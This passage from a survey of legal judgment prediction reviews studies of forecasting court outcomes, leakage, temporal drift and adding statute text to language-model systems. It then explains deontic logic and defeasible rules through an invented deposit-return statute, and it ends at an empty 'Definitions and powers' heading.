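The system is much more accurate when it assigns a high probability to an outcome. When it gave a plaintiff's win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and its equally confident forecasts of a loss were right 95% of the time. But it made forecasts this confident for only about one document in twenty. These figures count documents, not cases, so a lawsuit with 40 filings counts 40 times. A nearly certain forecast is very valuable to a funder deciding whether to invest in a claim, but most claims will not get one.

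More filings did not make the forecasts more certain. Lera and colleagues measured uncertainty with entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

The three p's are the probabilities of the three results. Entropy is 0 when one result is certain and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give about 0.80. Among cases of similar length, the average entropy stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 from the first filings to the last. Long cases were already harder to forecast at the beginning.

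Extra information about the facts, similar cases, judges and lawyers also helped least in the most uncertain cases. The law in those cases may have been unsettled, or the result may have depended on things not in the file, such as how badly one side wanted to settle. Lera and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

### Forecasts of the US Supreme Court

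Decisions of the US Supreme Court are easier to forecast in that lower courts have usually settled the facts, but harder in that the Court tends to choose cases in which the law could support either side. The Court also reverses most of the decisions it reviews, so a forecaster can be right most of the time by always predicting reversal.

Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, on about 1,000 decisions from the terms that began in 2010 to 2023. For each case, other language models had extracted information from the lower court's decision, the written briefs and the transcript of the oral argument. The fine-tuned model estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse, and a simulation combines the nine estimates into a forecast for the case. Stiglitz left out press commentary and the date of the decision, so the forecast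 uses only what was available when the oral argument ended. He then tested the model on the term that began in October 2024:

| Forecaster | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Human crowd on a prediction website | 81% | 76% |
| The Katz method, limited to information known at the argument | 68% | 73% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

The model scored highest on cases, and the crowd scored highest on votes. The crowd had an advantage because people could read commentary and change their forecasts until shortly before the decision. The term had fewer than 60 cases, so each one changes a score by almost two percentage points. The model beat the crowd by three or four cases and beat always predicting "reverse" by about five, which could easily be luck. Stiglitz also urges caution about the sample.

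Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the term began, so its training data cannot include the decisions. But if any of the language models that extracted the information were trained on text about the decisions, hints of the results could have entered the data.

An earlier contest shows why the "reverse" row is important. Ruger and colleagues tested a statistical method with only six features on the 2002 term, and it predicted 75% of the cases correctly, compared with 59% for legal experts. Stiglitz applied a slightly simplified version to the 2024 term, and it got 72% right, one point below always predicting "reverse".

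In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked four general-purpose chatbots to forecast every case argued in the term that began in October 2025, without training them for the task. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. All four models came out before the first argument, so they could not have learned the decisions in training. Stillwell and Harrington found that the usual scores overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' familiar ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case.

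The models systematically predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow technical grounds. If a model forecasts a six-to-three reversal with the conservative justices in the majority and the Court reverses unanimously, the model gets the winner and six of the nine votes right, although it may only have recalled which justices usually vote together. People who listen to the oral argument have a related problem. A July 2026 analysis of the same term in Legalytics, a newsletter on Supreme Court statistics, found that the justices' questions sometimes reveal who will win but not which justices will form the majority.

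Zheng and colleagues reported 91% accuracy on older Supreme Court cases, but those cases may have been in their models' training data. Stiglitz's model got 82% on cases that could not have been in its training data, even though it had much more information about each one. The gap suggests that training exposure may have raised the 91% figure, but this is weak evidence because the two tests used different cases and models.

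### When the law and the cases change

A forecasting system always applies what it learned from old cases to new ones, which is a problem if the law or the type of dispute has changed. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured the effect with 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: before the war (2008 to 2013), after Russia annexed Crimea (2014 to 2021), and since the full-scale invasion (2022 to 2026). He trained models on one period and tested them on all three. The models used the facts section of each published decision to classify whether the court had granted the claim, denied it or granted part of it. The study therefore measures how time affects the categorisation of decided cases. The effect on forecasting could be larger or smaller.

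The largest loss was for XLM-R Large, a transformer trained on many languages. After training on pre-war decisions, its macro-F1 was 68.2 on other pre-war decisions and 41.0 on decisions from the full-scale invasion, a loss of 27.2 points. About 9 of those points are due to the invasion-period cases being harder, since the same model scored only 59.1 on them even when it was trained on decisions from that period. The other 18 come from training on older decisions.

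Another Ukrainian study, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), found the same pattern in two large language models that had no training on the task. Their accuracy was 22 and 29 points lower on decisions from the invasion period than on pre-war ones.

Scores fell mostly when models trained on older decisions were tested on newer ones. The smaller version of XLM-R scored 69.3 on pre-war decisions after training on the invasion period, slightly higher than the 67.2 it scored after training on pre-war decisions. Ovcharov argues that law accumulates, so new decisions still cite many of the old rules, whereas old decisions cannot mention rules that did not exist yet. This is plausible, but one of his examples, the new criminal offence of collaborating with the enemy, can hardly explain a drop in civil and commercial cases. Changes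 to court procedure under martial law are a more likely cause.

Retraining helps if it follows the order of events. Ovcharov trained XLM-R Large on the three periods from oldest to newest. Its score on the invasion period rose by 19.0 points, and its score on pre-war decisions did not fall. When he reversed the order, the model lost 12.2 points on the invasion period because it forgot what it had learned first. Few countries go through changes as abrupt as Ukraine's, so the losses elsewhere may be smaller, but a test that mixes old and new cases at random will not reveal them.

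### What prediction after the fact is good for

Medvedeva and McBride argue that classifying decided cases by outcome has no value for litigants or their lawyers, since anyone can read the outcome in the judgment. They also worry that people will use such systems for real forecasts. ADELE, an academic project on VAT disputes in Italy and Bulgaria, has a website where users can enter their own claims and get a prediction. Its developers had not trained or tested the system on claims written by users, so its test scores do not show how well it predicts the outcomes of those claims.

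However, reading the judgment only helps someone interested in one case. Medvedeva herself, with Dam and colleagues, tried in *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts* to find eviction cases among all published Dutch judgments and determine whether the court had ordered the eviction, which researchers had previously done by hand. Forecasting also depends on identifying outcomes. Lera and colleagues used a language model to record how each lawsuit ended, and Watson and colleagues used one to label 32,030 claims for training. Leakage does no harm in outcome identification, because the system is supposed to find the passage that states the result.

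Outcome-based categorisation is harder to defend. Someone sorting old judgments has no reason to hide the verdict from the system, and a litigant doesn't have the judge's account of the facts. Leakage also undermines the use that Chalkidis and colleagues proposed for scholars, because it makes the correlations hard to interpret. If judges describe an applicant's injuries briefly whenever they reject the complaint, a model will associate short descriptions with rejection, and a scholar could mistake this writing habit for a reason for the decision.

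Watson and colleagues reply that published judgments are often the only material researchers can get. That is a good reason to develop methods on them, but only a test on documents written before the decision can show whether a method forecasts it.

Categorisation is a good way to test whether a system can apply the law to settled facts. The court's findings are the right input because the judge applies the rule to them. In the deposit case, a tester would tell the system that the landlord sent the list on day 35 and ask what he owes. The system needs the text of the rule to answer by reasoning rather than by recalling similar cases.

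## What does adding the statute to the input change?

A model can predict the right article without being given its text. To a classifier trained on CAIL2018, "Article 264" is one of 183 labels, and it would learn just as well if the article numbers were consistently swapped throughout the dataset. Researchers have therefore added statute features, which are information drawn from the text of the law, such as an article or its elements. These features usually improve article prediction, though often by only a few points. The evidence that they improve outcome prediction is weaker.

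### How one element turns theft into robbery

*Learning to Predict Charges for Criminal Cases with Legal Basis* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2017) reproduces a Chinese judgment in which the charge depends on a single element. In October 2011, a man carrying tools and a knife tried to steal the battery from a farm vehicle. The victim saw him and chased him, and the man wounded the victim with the knife. The court convicted the man of robbery and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 1,000 yuan.

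Article 264 of the Criminal Law punishes theft and Article 263 punishes robbery. Under Article 269, a thief who uses violence on the spot to resist capture commits robbery.

| Element | Theft | Robbery under Article 269 | The battery case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to take someone else's property | Required | Required | Yes |
| Uses or threatens violence on the spot to resist capture | Not required | Required | Yes, with a knife |

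Most of the description (the tools, the battery, the early hour) is typical of theft, so a classifier that relies on the overall wording may well output theft, or possibly assault because of the wound. A system that has Article 269 can check whether the man used violence to escape. If he had simply run away, the charge would have been theft.

### How a statute enters a predictor

The simplest method, which TopJudge follows, uses the article only as a label, so the wording of the article plays no role.

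Other systems compare the wording with the facts through attention, which lets a neural network give some parts of a text more weight than others. Luo and colleagues first ran 321 simple classifiers, one for each article in their data, to shortlist the articles most likely to apply. A neural network then turned the facts and each shortlisted article into vectors, and used the facts to decide how much weight to give each article and each word and sentence in it. The final layer combined the weighted articles with the facts to predict the charge. They trained the model on 50,000 judgments and reported that the articles clearly improved charge prediction. The model also worked on news reports of crimes, written in a very different style.

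Attention can also run the other way, with the statute determining which sentences of the case matter. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, compute a vector q from the text of each statute and a vector k from each sentence of the case:

score of sentence j = (k_j · q) / √100

The product k_j · q is large when the sentence matches the statute, and 100 is the length of the vectors. The formula that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities then turns these scores into weights. Suppose that, for the robbery article, the sentence saying that the man went to the victim's house scores 0, the one saying that he tried to take the battery scores 1, and the one saying that he wounded the victim scores 2. The weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the sentence about the wound gets two-thirds of the weight in the vector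 that the model uses to decide whether the robbery article applies.

A checklist of elements is more explicit. The system answers a fixed set of questions about the case, such as whether the defendant used violence, and the answers become part of the input. Several Chinese projects have used such elements to separate similar charges. The checklist directs the system to the decisive fact, but someone has to write the questions. Luo and colleagues describe an early system whose designers chose the factors by hand for just two charges, and argue that this approach is hard to extend to a whole criminal code. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking Qwen2 three questions about conduct, justification and responsibility that fit every offence. However, the answers don't distinguish theft from robbery.

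Systems built on language models usually retrieve the law instead. A program searches a collection of legal texts and adds the best matches to the prompt. The collection can be updated without retraining the model, but the answer depends on the search finding the right text.

### Telling similar articles apart

Articles that resemble each other cause many of the errors. LADAN, a neural network that Nuo Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares similar articles and emphasises the features that distinguish them. Retests give different estimates of how much this helps. On 1,000 CAIL2018 cases sampled evenly across charges, LADAN had a macro-F1 of 69.5 for charges, against 43.5 for TopJudge. On another selection from CAIL2018, the two were almost level, at 80.1 and 80.0. The difference may arise because the evenly sampled test contains more rare charges. Plain BERT, which had no access to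 the articles, scored 83.3 on the evenly sampled test, so a network that processes language better can make up for not having the statute.

### Predicting the statute as a task in itself

Statute prediction means listing every provision relevant to a case, without deciding who wins. Pawar and colleagues tested two methods on about 66,000 Indian cases and 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Indian cases were labelled by which of 100 sections of the Indian Penal Code applied, and the European cases by which of ten Convention articles the state had allegedly violated. Many of the texts named the relevant sections, so the researchers replaced every number with a fixed character. This also hid dates and sums of money. They considered these unimportant for this task, although in Chinese theft and fraud cases the amount can decide the sentencing range.

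The attention model had a macro-F1 of 0.763 on the European cases but only 0.355 on the Indian ones. The Indian task has ten times as many labels, and some of its sections are very similar, such as section 341 on wrongful restraint and section 342 on wrongful confinement. By the similarity measure Pawar and colleagues used, 67 pairs of Indian sections were close in meaning, while no pair of European articles was. LADAN scored slightly higher, with 0.781 on the European cases and 0.389 on the Indian ones, but it is unclear whether those tests hid the section numbers.

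To see how much the wording contributes, the researchers ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system and measures the loss. They replaced each statute's text vector with random numbers and retrained the model. Macro-F1 fell from 0.355 to 0.322 on the Indian cases and from 0.763 to 0.692 on the European ones. So the wording helps, but the model learns most of what it needs from which sentences went with which label in past cases.

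The other method needs no training. It prompts a language model to decide whether a statute applies, given the statute's text and a summary of the case. To save computation, it checks only the five Indian sections or three European articles that the attention model ranked highest, so it cannot find an applicable statute ranked lower. With GPT-4o mini, the best macro-F1 on a sample of 1,000 Indian cases was 0.269, compared with 0.331 for the attention model. On the European cases, the best was 0.625. Stronger models would probably do better.

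The prompt may also be at fault. Its instructions state that an article applies if "at least one event or condition" in the case matches one in the article. That rule would make the robbery article apply to every theft, because both involve taking property. GPT-4o mini found 89% of the relevant articles for the European cases, but more than half of the articles it selected were wrong.

### Are the explanations any good?

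The attention model explains a prediction by showing the sentences with the highest weights. Pawar and colleagues tested whether the predictions depended on these sentences. Deleting them from the Indian cases changed 43% of predictions, while keeping only those sentences left 71% unchanged. In the longer European cases, deleting them changed only 12% of predictions, probably because the same facts appear several times. These figures measure how well the explanation reflects the model's behaviour, not whether the legal reasoning is right.

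The researchers themselves rated samples of the prompted models' written explanations from 0 to 2, and the averages were between 1.71 and 1.95. They rated only explanations of correct predictions. Even so, one explanation included the claim that the right to a fair trial does not cover civil disputes, although the text of the article expressly includes them.

*PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides something better to compare explanations with. In 1,623 Indian Supreme Court cases, legal experts marked 7,450 passages that explain why a section of the Penal Code applies. The dataset covers seven sections, including murder, rioting, cheating and destroying evidence. The experts chose clearly distinct sections, leaving out the closely related provisions on culpable homicide, and included only cases in which the court upheld the section. These choices make the task easier than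 a lawyer's.

InLegalBERT, a version of BERT trained on Indian legal text, had the highest reported macro-F1, 0.82, although its scores for the seven sections average 0.79. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, reached 0.75. Both did poorly on criminal intimidation, scoring 0.45 and 0.54. Models prompted to explore several lines of reasoning at once did much worse, scoring 0.13 to 0.21.

Legal experts then rated how well each explanation supported the predicted section, from 0 to 4. GPT-4 averaged 3.91 and Llama 3.1 averaged 3.16. These ratings look too generous. In one published example, a sentence about compensation for land received full marks as an explanation for the section on destroying evidence. The experts also rated only 49 explanations per model. GPT-4's explanations shared little wording with the passages the experts had marked.

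Correct labels are not enough, because a system can reach them for the wrong reasons. In a case about a disturbance at a hospital, GPT-4 correctly predicted rioting but justified it with a passage about a scuffle, which alone does not establish the elements of rioting. The experts had marked a different passage, in which the accused led a group that assaulted the chief medical officer and threatened other staff. Similarly, a system could predict robbery in the battery case because the man carried a knife, and would then be wrong about a thief who carried one but never used it.

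### What language models retrieve, and when

*GLARE* (Yang, Deng and Dou, 2025) lets a language model call on three kinds of help as it works through a Chinese criminal case. The model first proposes charges, and a program adds similar ones and others that often occur with them. The model then receives five earlier cases, each with a prepared explanation of why one charge fits and the similar ones do not. It also searches the web for legal texts whenever it needs a definition or a threshold. The system predicts articles and charges but not sentences.

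With Alibaba's QwQ-32B model, GLARE predicted 89.7% of charges and 91.3% of articles correctly on the evenly sampled CAIL2018 test. Without the search for legal texts, it predicted 89.6% and 90.4%. Without precedents, it predicted only 80.0% and 81.6%, worse than QwQ-32B alone (82.5% and 84.0%). The extra candidate charges may have confused the model when it had no examples to help it choose between them. The search for legal texts therefore added very little when the model had precedents, and did not make up for their absence.

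*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from much the same team, in which a model with 8 billion weights writes search queries while it reasons. It can search 491 articles of the criminal law, earlier cases, 7,214 clauses from judicial interpretations (binding guidance on how to apply the law) and 64 sections of sentencing guidelines. Each search returns at most four passages. The researchers did not test the system without the articles, so the closest comparison is between the untrained model with and without all four search tools. The tools raised its accuracy on CAIL2018 from 60.9% to 62.9% for articles, from 56.9% to 58.2% for charges and from 8.7% to 10.2% for prison terms.

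Training made far more difference. Fine-tuning on successful attempts raised the three scores to 79.9%, 76.6% and 20.0%. Reinforcement learning that also rewarded good search queries raised them to 82.1%, 79.4% and 22.1%. BERT scored 80.6%, 76.4% and 19.2% on the same test without any law in its input.

*VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several language models, each with a role in a simulated court. One extracts the key facts, and another searches a library of statutes and picks about five articles. A third, fine-tuned on Chinese cases, drafts a decision. A fourth checks the draft against the articles, similar cases and short rules the system has drawn from earlier cases, and can send it back for revision up to three times. A fifth writes the final judgment.

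To make sure the models had not seen the answers, Liao and colleagues also tested VERDICT on 8,199 judgments from 2025. It predicted the article correctly in 90.6% of cases, the charge in 85.8% and the range of the prison term in 45.7%. DeepSeek-V3, a general model, scored 83.0%, 81.4% and 35.4%. Every language model in the comparison had the same statutes, so the comparison measures the value of the rest of the system rather than of the statutes. Removing the earlier cases and distilled rules lowered VERDICT's accuracy on articles to 86.6%.

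*NyayaRAG* tested statutes in a different task, predicting whether an Indian appeal succeeds. In cases with a single outcome, Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, was right 62.3% of the time when it had a summary of the judgment and 67.1% when it also had the statutes. However, the summaries were supposed to include the court's ruling, and the statutes were the ones the judgment cited, so both inputs exist only after the decision. Accuracy was 51.1% with only the facts and 50.6% with the facts, statutes and precedents. The researchers did not test facts and statutes without precedents.

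### Naming the article or predicting the outcome

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy retrieval added in these comparisons.

| What the researchers compared | Article | Charge or result of appeal |
|---|---|---|
| GLARE with and without the search for legal texts | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| LegalEvolver's untrained model with and without all search tools, one defendant | +2.0 | +1.3 |
| The same model, several defendants | +4.7 | +2.3 |
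| NyayaRAG, facts with and without statutes and precedents | Not tested | −0.6 |
| NyayaRAG, summary of the whole judgment with and without statutes | Not tested | +4.8 |

GLARE's test had 1,000 cases, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points is one case. The only large gain in predicting the outcome came from the test whose input could already contain the ruling. In the cases with several defendants, the search tools lowered accuracy on prison terms from 9.0% to 7.9%.

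Naming the article and predicting the outcome are separate skills because the same article often applies whichever side wins. In the deposit case, the same part of the statute applies whether the landlord sent the list on day 28 or day 35. A system that finds it has named the right law either way, but the tenant receives nothing in one case and 2,000 in the other. The section on murder is relevant to an appeal whether or not the conviction stands. In Chinese criminal cases, the article and the charge are closely linked, so improvements in predicting one tend to carry over to the other, but the defendant's sentence depends on much more than the article.

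Statutes are probably most useful for rare and easily confused charges, where a model has few past cases to learn from. On such charges, GLARE predicted 90.7% correctly, compared with 84.6% for the same model with ordinary precedents and 78.4% for the model on its own. But the test did not separate the effect of the legal texts from the effect of the extra charges and explanations GLARE also supplied.

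### When the article is wrong or out of date

As in TopJudge's chain of predictions, a wrong article misleads the later steps, because the system looks for the elements of the wrong offence and chooses a sentence from the wrong range. Searching for more law does not necessarily correct the mistake. Yang, Tan and colleagues found that models often settle on a charge early and then search only for texts about it. In their example, a man borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. A model that initially predicts fraud may search for "elements of the crime of fraud" and find an accurate text that doesn't help. Whether the case is fraud or theft depends on whether the victim meant to hand over the phone for good or only to lend it.

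Liao and colleagues describe a case where the right article was hard to choose even with the statutes available. A man drinking at a public barbecue stall beat a stranger with a beer bottle because the stranger had looked at him. VERDICT's first draft applied Article 234, on intentional injury, because the victim had a minor injury. The checking model rejected the draft because the attack was unprovoked and happened in a public place, and VERDICT changed its answer to Article 293, on picking quarrels and provoking trouble. The system relied on a rule, distilled from earlier cases, that linked public places and venting anger to Article 293. Two other systems chose Article 234, though one of them had retrieved earlier cases under both articles.

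Pawar and colleagues note that their attention model can use only the statutes it was trained on, whereas a prompted model can apply a new or amended one if the prompt contains the current text. When India replaced its Penal Code in July 2024, murder moved from section 302 to section 103, but a classifier trained on older cases will still predict 302. The 2025 test of VERDICT cannot measure this weakness, because it includes only cases whose articles and charges also appear in CAIL2018.

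A system that always retrieves the current law would also apply the wrong code in some cases, because the old Indian code still applies to offences committed before the change. GLARE searches today's web to decide cases from 2018 or earlier, so it may find thresholds that did not exist when the court ruled. A reliable system would need to store the dates when each provision was in force and compare them with the date of the offence.

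## What is deontic logic, and how much of a statute can it express?

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, gives words such as "must" and "may" exact rules of inference, so that a person or a program can derive the consequences of a statute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), medieval Islamic and European thinkers compared obligation with necessity, but the modern subject dates from *Deontic Logic* (1951), a paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Computer scientists have used it to represent legal knowledge since the early 1980s.

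Standard deontic logic fails on some ordinary legal sentences. Later versions handle exceptions and penalties well enough to derive the 2,000 in the deposit case, but they are much weaker on provisions that define terms or confer powers.

### Obligatory, permitted and forbidden

Let p stand for "the landlord returns the deposit by day 30". Then O p means that p is obligatory, P p that it is permitted and F p that it is forbidden. With ¬ for "not", the other two operators can be defined from the first:

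P p = ¬O¬p (p is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory)

F p = O¬p (p is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory)

Under these definitions, every act is obligatory, forbidden or neither. Von Wright's example of an act that is neither is smoking in a smoking compartment, where a passenger may smoke and may also refrain.

Standard deontic logic adds three principles to ordinary logic:

| Principle | Formula | Meaning |
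|---|---|---|
| K | O(p → q) → (O p → O q) | If "if p then q" is obligatory and p is obligatory, so is q |
| D | O p → ¬O¬p | Nobody has a duty both to do something and not to do it |
| Necessitation | If p is a logical truth, then O p | Logical truths are always obligatory |

Necessitation sounds strange, and most logicians accept it for technical convenience. Von Wright rejected it in 1951, according to lecture slides from Université Paris-Dauphine. D is closer to common sense, since together with the definition of P it means that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) found in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* that even the best models they tested were inconsistent in making this inference.

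Logicians usually interpret the formulas using possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. A world is acceptable if everyone in it does what the rules require. O p is true if p happens in every acceptable world, P p if it happens in at least one, and F p if it happens in none. D holds because the theory assumes there is always at least one acceptable world.

O p does not imply p, because the real world need not be an acceptable one. The landlord in the deposit case had a duty to return the money but kept it. A logic in which obligations were always fulfilled could not represent a broken duty, which is what most lawsuits allege.

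### Ross's paradox

In 1941 the Danish jurist Alf Ross found a conclusion that standard deontic logic later could not avoid. Suppose that a person must mail a letter (m). Let b stand for burning it and ∨ for "or":

1. m → (m ∨ b), by ordinary logic, since "m or b" is true whenever m is.
2. O(m → (m ∨ b)), by necessitation.
3. O m → O(m ∨ b), by K.

So a person who must mail the letter must mail it or burn it. Burning the letter fulfils this second duty but makes the first impossible to fulfil.

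The usual defence is that the duty to mail the letter still stands and no step in the proof permits anyone to burn it. Von Wright (1967), in *Deontic Logics*, reported that he had tried to be satisfied with this defence and had never quite succeeded. The defence works if the only question is whether a person has broken any duty. It works less well for a program that lists every duty it can derive and reports how many the person has met. Such a program would credit a landlord who burned the tenant's 1,000 with meeting the duty to return it or burn it.

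### Free choice permission

"You may work or relax" normally tells the listener that she may work and that she may also relax, as she chooses. Standard deontic logic does not support that inference, because P(p ∨ q) requires only that one of the two happens in some acceptable world. Von Wright pointed out that simply adding the inference as a new principle leads to disaster. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, set out the proof:

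1. P p → P(p ∨ q), by the same reasoning as in Ross's paradox.
2. P(p ∨ q) → (P p and P q), by the new principle.
3. P p → P q, from the first two lines.

Since q can be anything, one permission makes everything permissible. A diner who may order soup may also leave without paying.

Leaving the principle out also causes problems. Governatori and Rotolo describe a shop that lets online customers either exchange clothes that do not fit or keep them and receive a refund of 10. A customer who is entitled to an exchange, and chooses it, must return the item in its original package. A program that cannot infer "exchange" from "exchange or refund" never derives the entitlement, so it never derives the duty to return the item in its original package.

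Their solution first separates two kinds of permission. An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if some norm expressly allows it. For strong permission, they then drop the first line of the proof and let a permission containing "or" split into separate permissions only for options that are not forbidden. The shop's customer may exchange the item, but once she has, she may not also claim the refund.

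The distinction matters in law because statutes often leave cases unaddressed. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a website that stores people's search data before any law deals with the practice. Under the standard definitions, anything not forbidden is permitted, so the storage is permitted and the law cannot have gaps. That is a sensible default in criminal law, where courts may not punish what no law prohibits, but a bad one for a tax office, which usually needs a legal basis for what it does.

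### Duties that arise from a breach

Many legal duties exist only because someone has broken another duty. Logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations, and paying double the deposit is one. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed with four sentences that standard deontic logic cannot represent them properly:

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours | O g |
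| It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming | O(g → t) |
| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming | ¬g → O¬t |
| He does not go | ¬g |

The sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. But their formulas lead to a contradiction:

1. O g → O t, from the second formula by K.
2. O t, from that line and the first formula.
3. O¬t, from the third and fourth formulas.
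4. ¬O¬t, from O t by D, which contradicts line 3.

The second and third formulas differ in form, but giving them the same form does not solve the problem, because one of Chisholm's sentences then becomes redundant. If the third sentence becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from O g, because Jones goes in every acceptable world and the conditional is therefore true in all of them. For the same reason, O g also implies that if Jones stays at home he ought to say he is coming. If the second sentence becomes g → O t, it follows from the fact that he does not go.

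In the deposit case, let r stand for returning 1,000 on time and d for paying 2,000. The formulas are O r, ¬r → O d and ¬r. They give O r and O d, which standard deontic logic combines into O(r and d). So in every acceptable world, the landlord returns 1,000 on time and also pays a 2,000 penalty for not having done so. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. It is almost as bad as a contradiction, but it isn't one, because the invented statute never forbids a landlord who returns the deposit on time from paying double.

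This problem arises because standard deontic logic sorts worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable. Once the landlord has missed the deadline, every world still open to him is unacceptable, whether or not he pays the penalty. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains that a logic needs several levels to tell these worlds apart. The best worlds are those where he returns the deposit on time, the next best are those where he misses the deadline and pays 2,000, and the worst are those where he does neither. "If r does not happen, d is obligatory" then means that d happens in the best of the worlds without r.

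It is still unclear when such a conditional duty becomes an actual one. One view is that this happens as soon as the condition is true. James Forrester published a well-known counterexample in 1984, using the rule that anyone who commits murder must do it gently. If Doe is going to kill his mother, then on this view he has a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still choose not to kill her. A stricter view is that the duty becomes actual only once nobody can change the condition. This view suits courts well because they mostly judge past events. On day 10, a landlord who intends to keep the deposit has no duty to pay 2,000, because he can still return it. On day 31 he can't undo the breach, so he has a duty to pay.

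In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) found that the choice between such logics changed how many of a language model's explanations a program could verify.

### Rules that give way

Legal rules also have exceptions, which ordinary logic handles badly because adding premises never removes a conclusion. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, recall Plato's example of a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend. He ought to return it, but that conclusion no longer holds if we learn that the friend has since gone mad.

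Statutes usually state a general duty in one place and put exceptions in others, sometimes years later. Defeasible logic copies that arrangement. A rule that borrowers must return things, for example, need not list exceptions such as the lender having gone mad or a court having seized the things. A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, supports its conclusion unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. A strict rule, written with →, has no exceptions and suits definitions and arithmetic.

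Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo and others have combined this approach with the deontic operators. They distinguish norms from the obligations that norms produce. Two norms in the same legal system may conflict, for instance when one forbids what the other permits. But a person cannot be both forbidden and permitted to do the same thing, so the logic must resolve the conflict before deriving a conclusion. *A Deontic Argumentation Framework* specifies which statements conflict and uses a priority relation, written >, to record which rule is stronger.

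Roughly, the program accepts a conclusion such as O r if there is a rule for it whose conditions are all met and no strict proof of the opposite. Every rule that supports a clashing conclusion, such as permission not to do r, must also either have a condition that fails or lose to a stronger rule. If two rules clash and neither is stronger, the program draws neither conclusion. Governatori and Rotolo call this attitude prudent, but a judge has to decide the case one way or the other.

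The priorities usually come from outside the two rules. Lawyers have long-standing maxims for setting them, such as that a later law overrides an earlier one and a specific rule overrides a general one. But a program that applies the second maxim mechanically can go wrong. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) warns that it may interfere with the possibility of breaking a norm. In the deposit case, the sentence about landlords who fail to return the deposit is more specific than the sentence about landlords in general. If it therefore overrode the general duty, the landlord would have no duty to return the money, so keeping it would break no rule and incur no penalty. The formalisation has to distinguish exceptions, which cancel a duty, from breaches, which leave the duty in place and add a consequence.

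For breaches, the logic uses chains. The rule

a ⇒ O b ⊗ O c

means that if a holds, b is obligatory, and if b is obligatory and does not happen, c becomes obligatory to make up for it. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) combined an operator of this kind with permissions that serve as exceptions to duties. The deposit case needs both.

### Deriving the 2,000

The invented statute becomes one strict rule, two defeasible rules and one priority:

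s: list sent after day 30 → list not in time

r1: tenancy ended ⇒ O(return 1,000 by day 30) ⊗ O(pay 2,000)

r2: damage, list in time ⇒ P(not return 1,000)

r2 > r1

With the facts as before, the derivation runs as follows:

1. The tenancy ended, so r1 supports a duty to return 1,000 by day 30.
2. Only r2 could defeat that duty. It requires a list in time, and by s the list was not in time, so r2 does not apply.
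3. The landlord therefore had a duty to return 1,000 by day 30.
4. He did not return it, so he broke the duty.
5. The chain in r1 moves to its second part, and he must pay 2,000.

If he had sent the list on day 28, r2 would have applied and, being stronger, would have defeated the duty in step 3. Without that duty there would have been no breach, so he would have owed nothing instead of 2,000.

The person who writes the formulas must decide things that the statute leaves open. The statute does not state that its second sentence takes priority over its first. An English reader infers this from "may keep", but in a program it has to be written out as r2 > r1.

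It is also unclear whether the 2,000 replaces the 1,000 or is added to it. After step 5 the program has derived both duties, which would add up to 3,000. The deposit case treats the 2,000 as the whole debt, so the second duty has to replace the first. In *Avoiding pragmatic oddity*, Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo extend the logic so that it cannot combine a duty with the duty that compensates for its breach. They want the solution to be part of a general treatment of contrary-to-duty obligations and simple enough for a computer to apply efficiently.

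Then there is the question of missing evidence. Suppose that nobody can prove when the landlord sent the list. The program cannot establish "list in time", so r2 fails and he owes 2,000. But a programmer might have written the first rule differently:

r1*: tenancy ended, list not in time ⇒ O(return 1,000 by day 30) ⊗ O(pay 2,000)

This version gives the same answers as the first for a list sent on day 28 or day 35. If the date is unknown, the program cannot establish "list not in time" either, and the landlord owes nothing. The first version puts the burden of proof on the landlord, and the second puts it on the tenant. The invented statute does not mention the burden of proof, so a programmer could decide who bears it without noticing.

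A tax program could compute the correct amount without deontic operators, using an ordinary instruction: if the landlord kept the deposit without both damage and a list in time, he owes twice the deposit. The operators also record that he owes the 2,000 because he broke a duty. That matters if another law refuses a licence to landlords who have broken their duties to tenants. It also matters if the tenant asks on day 20 what the landlord must do, because the ordinary instruction gives no result until the money is overdue.

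### Definitions and powers

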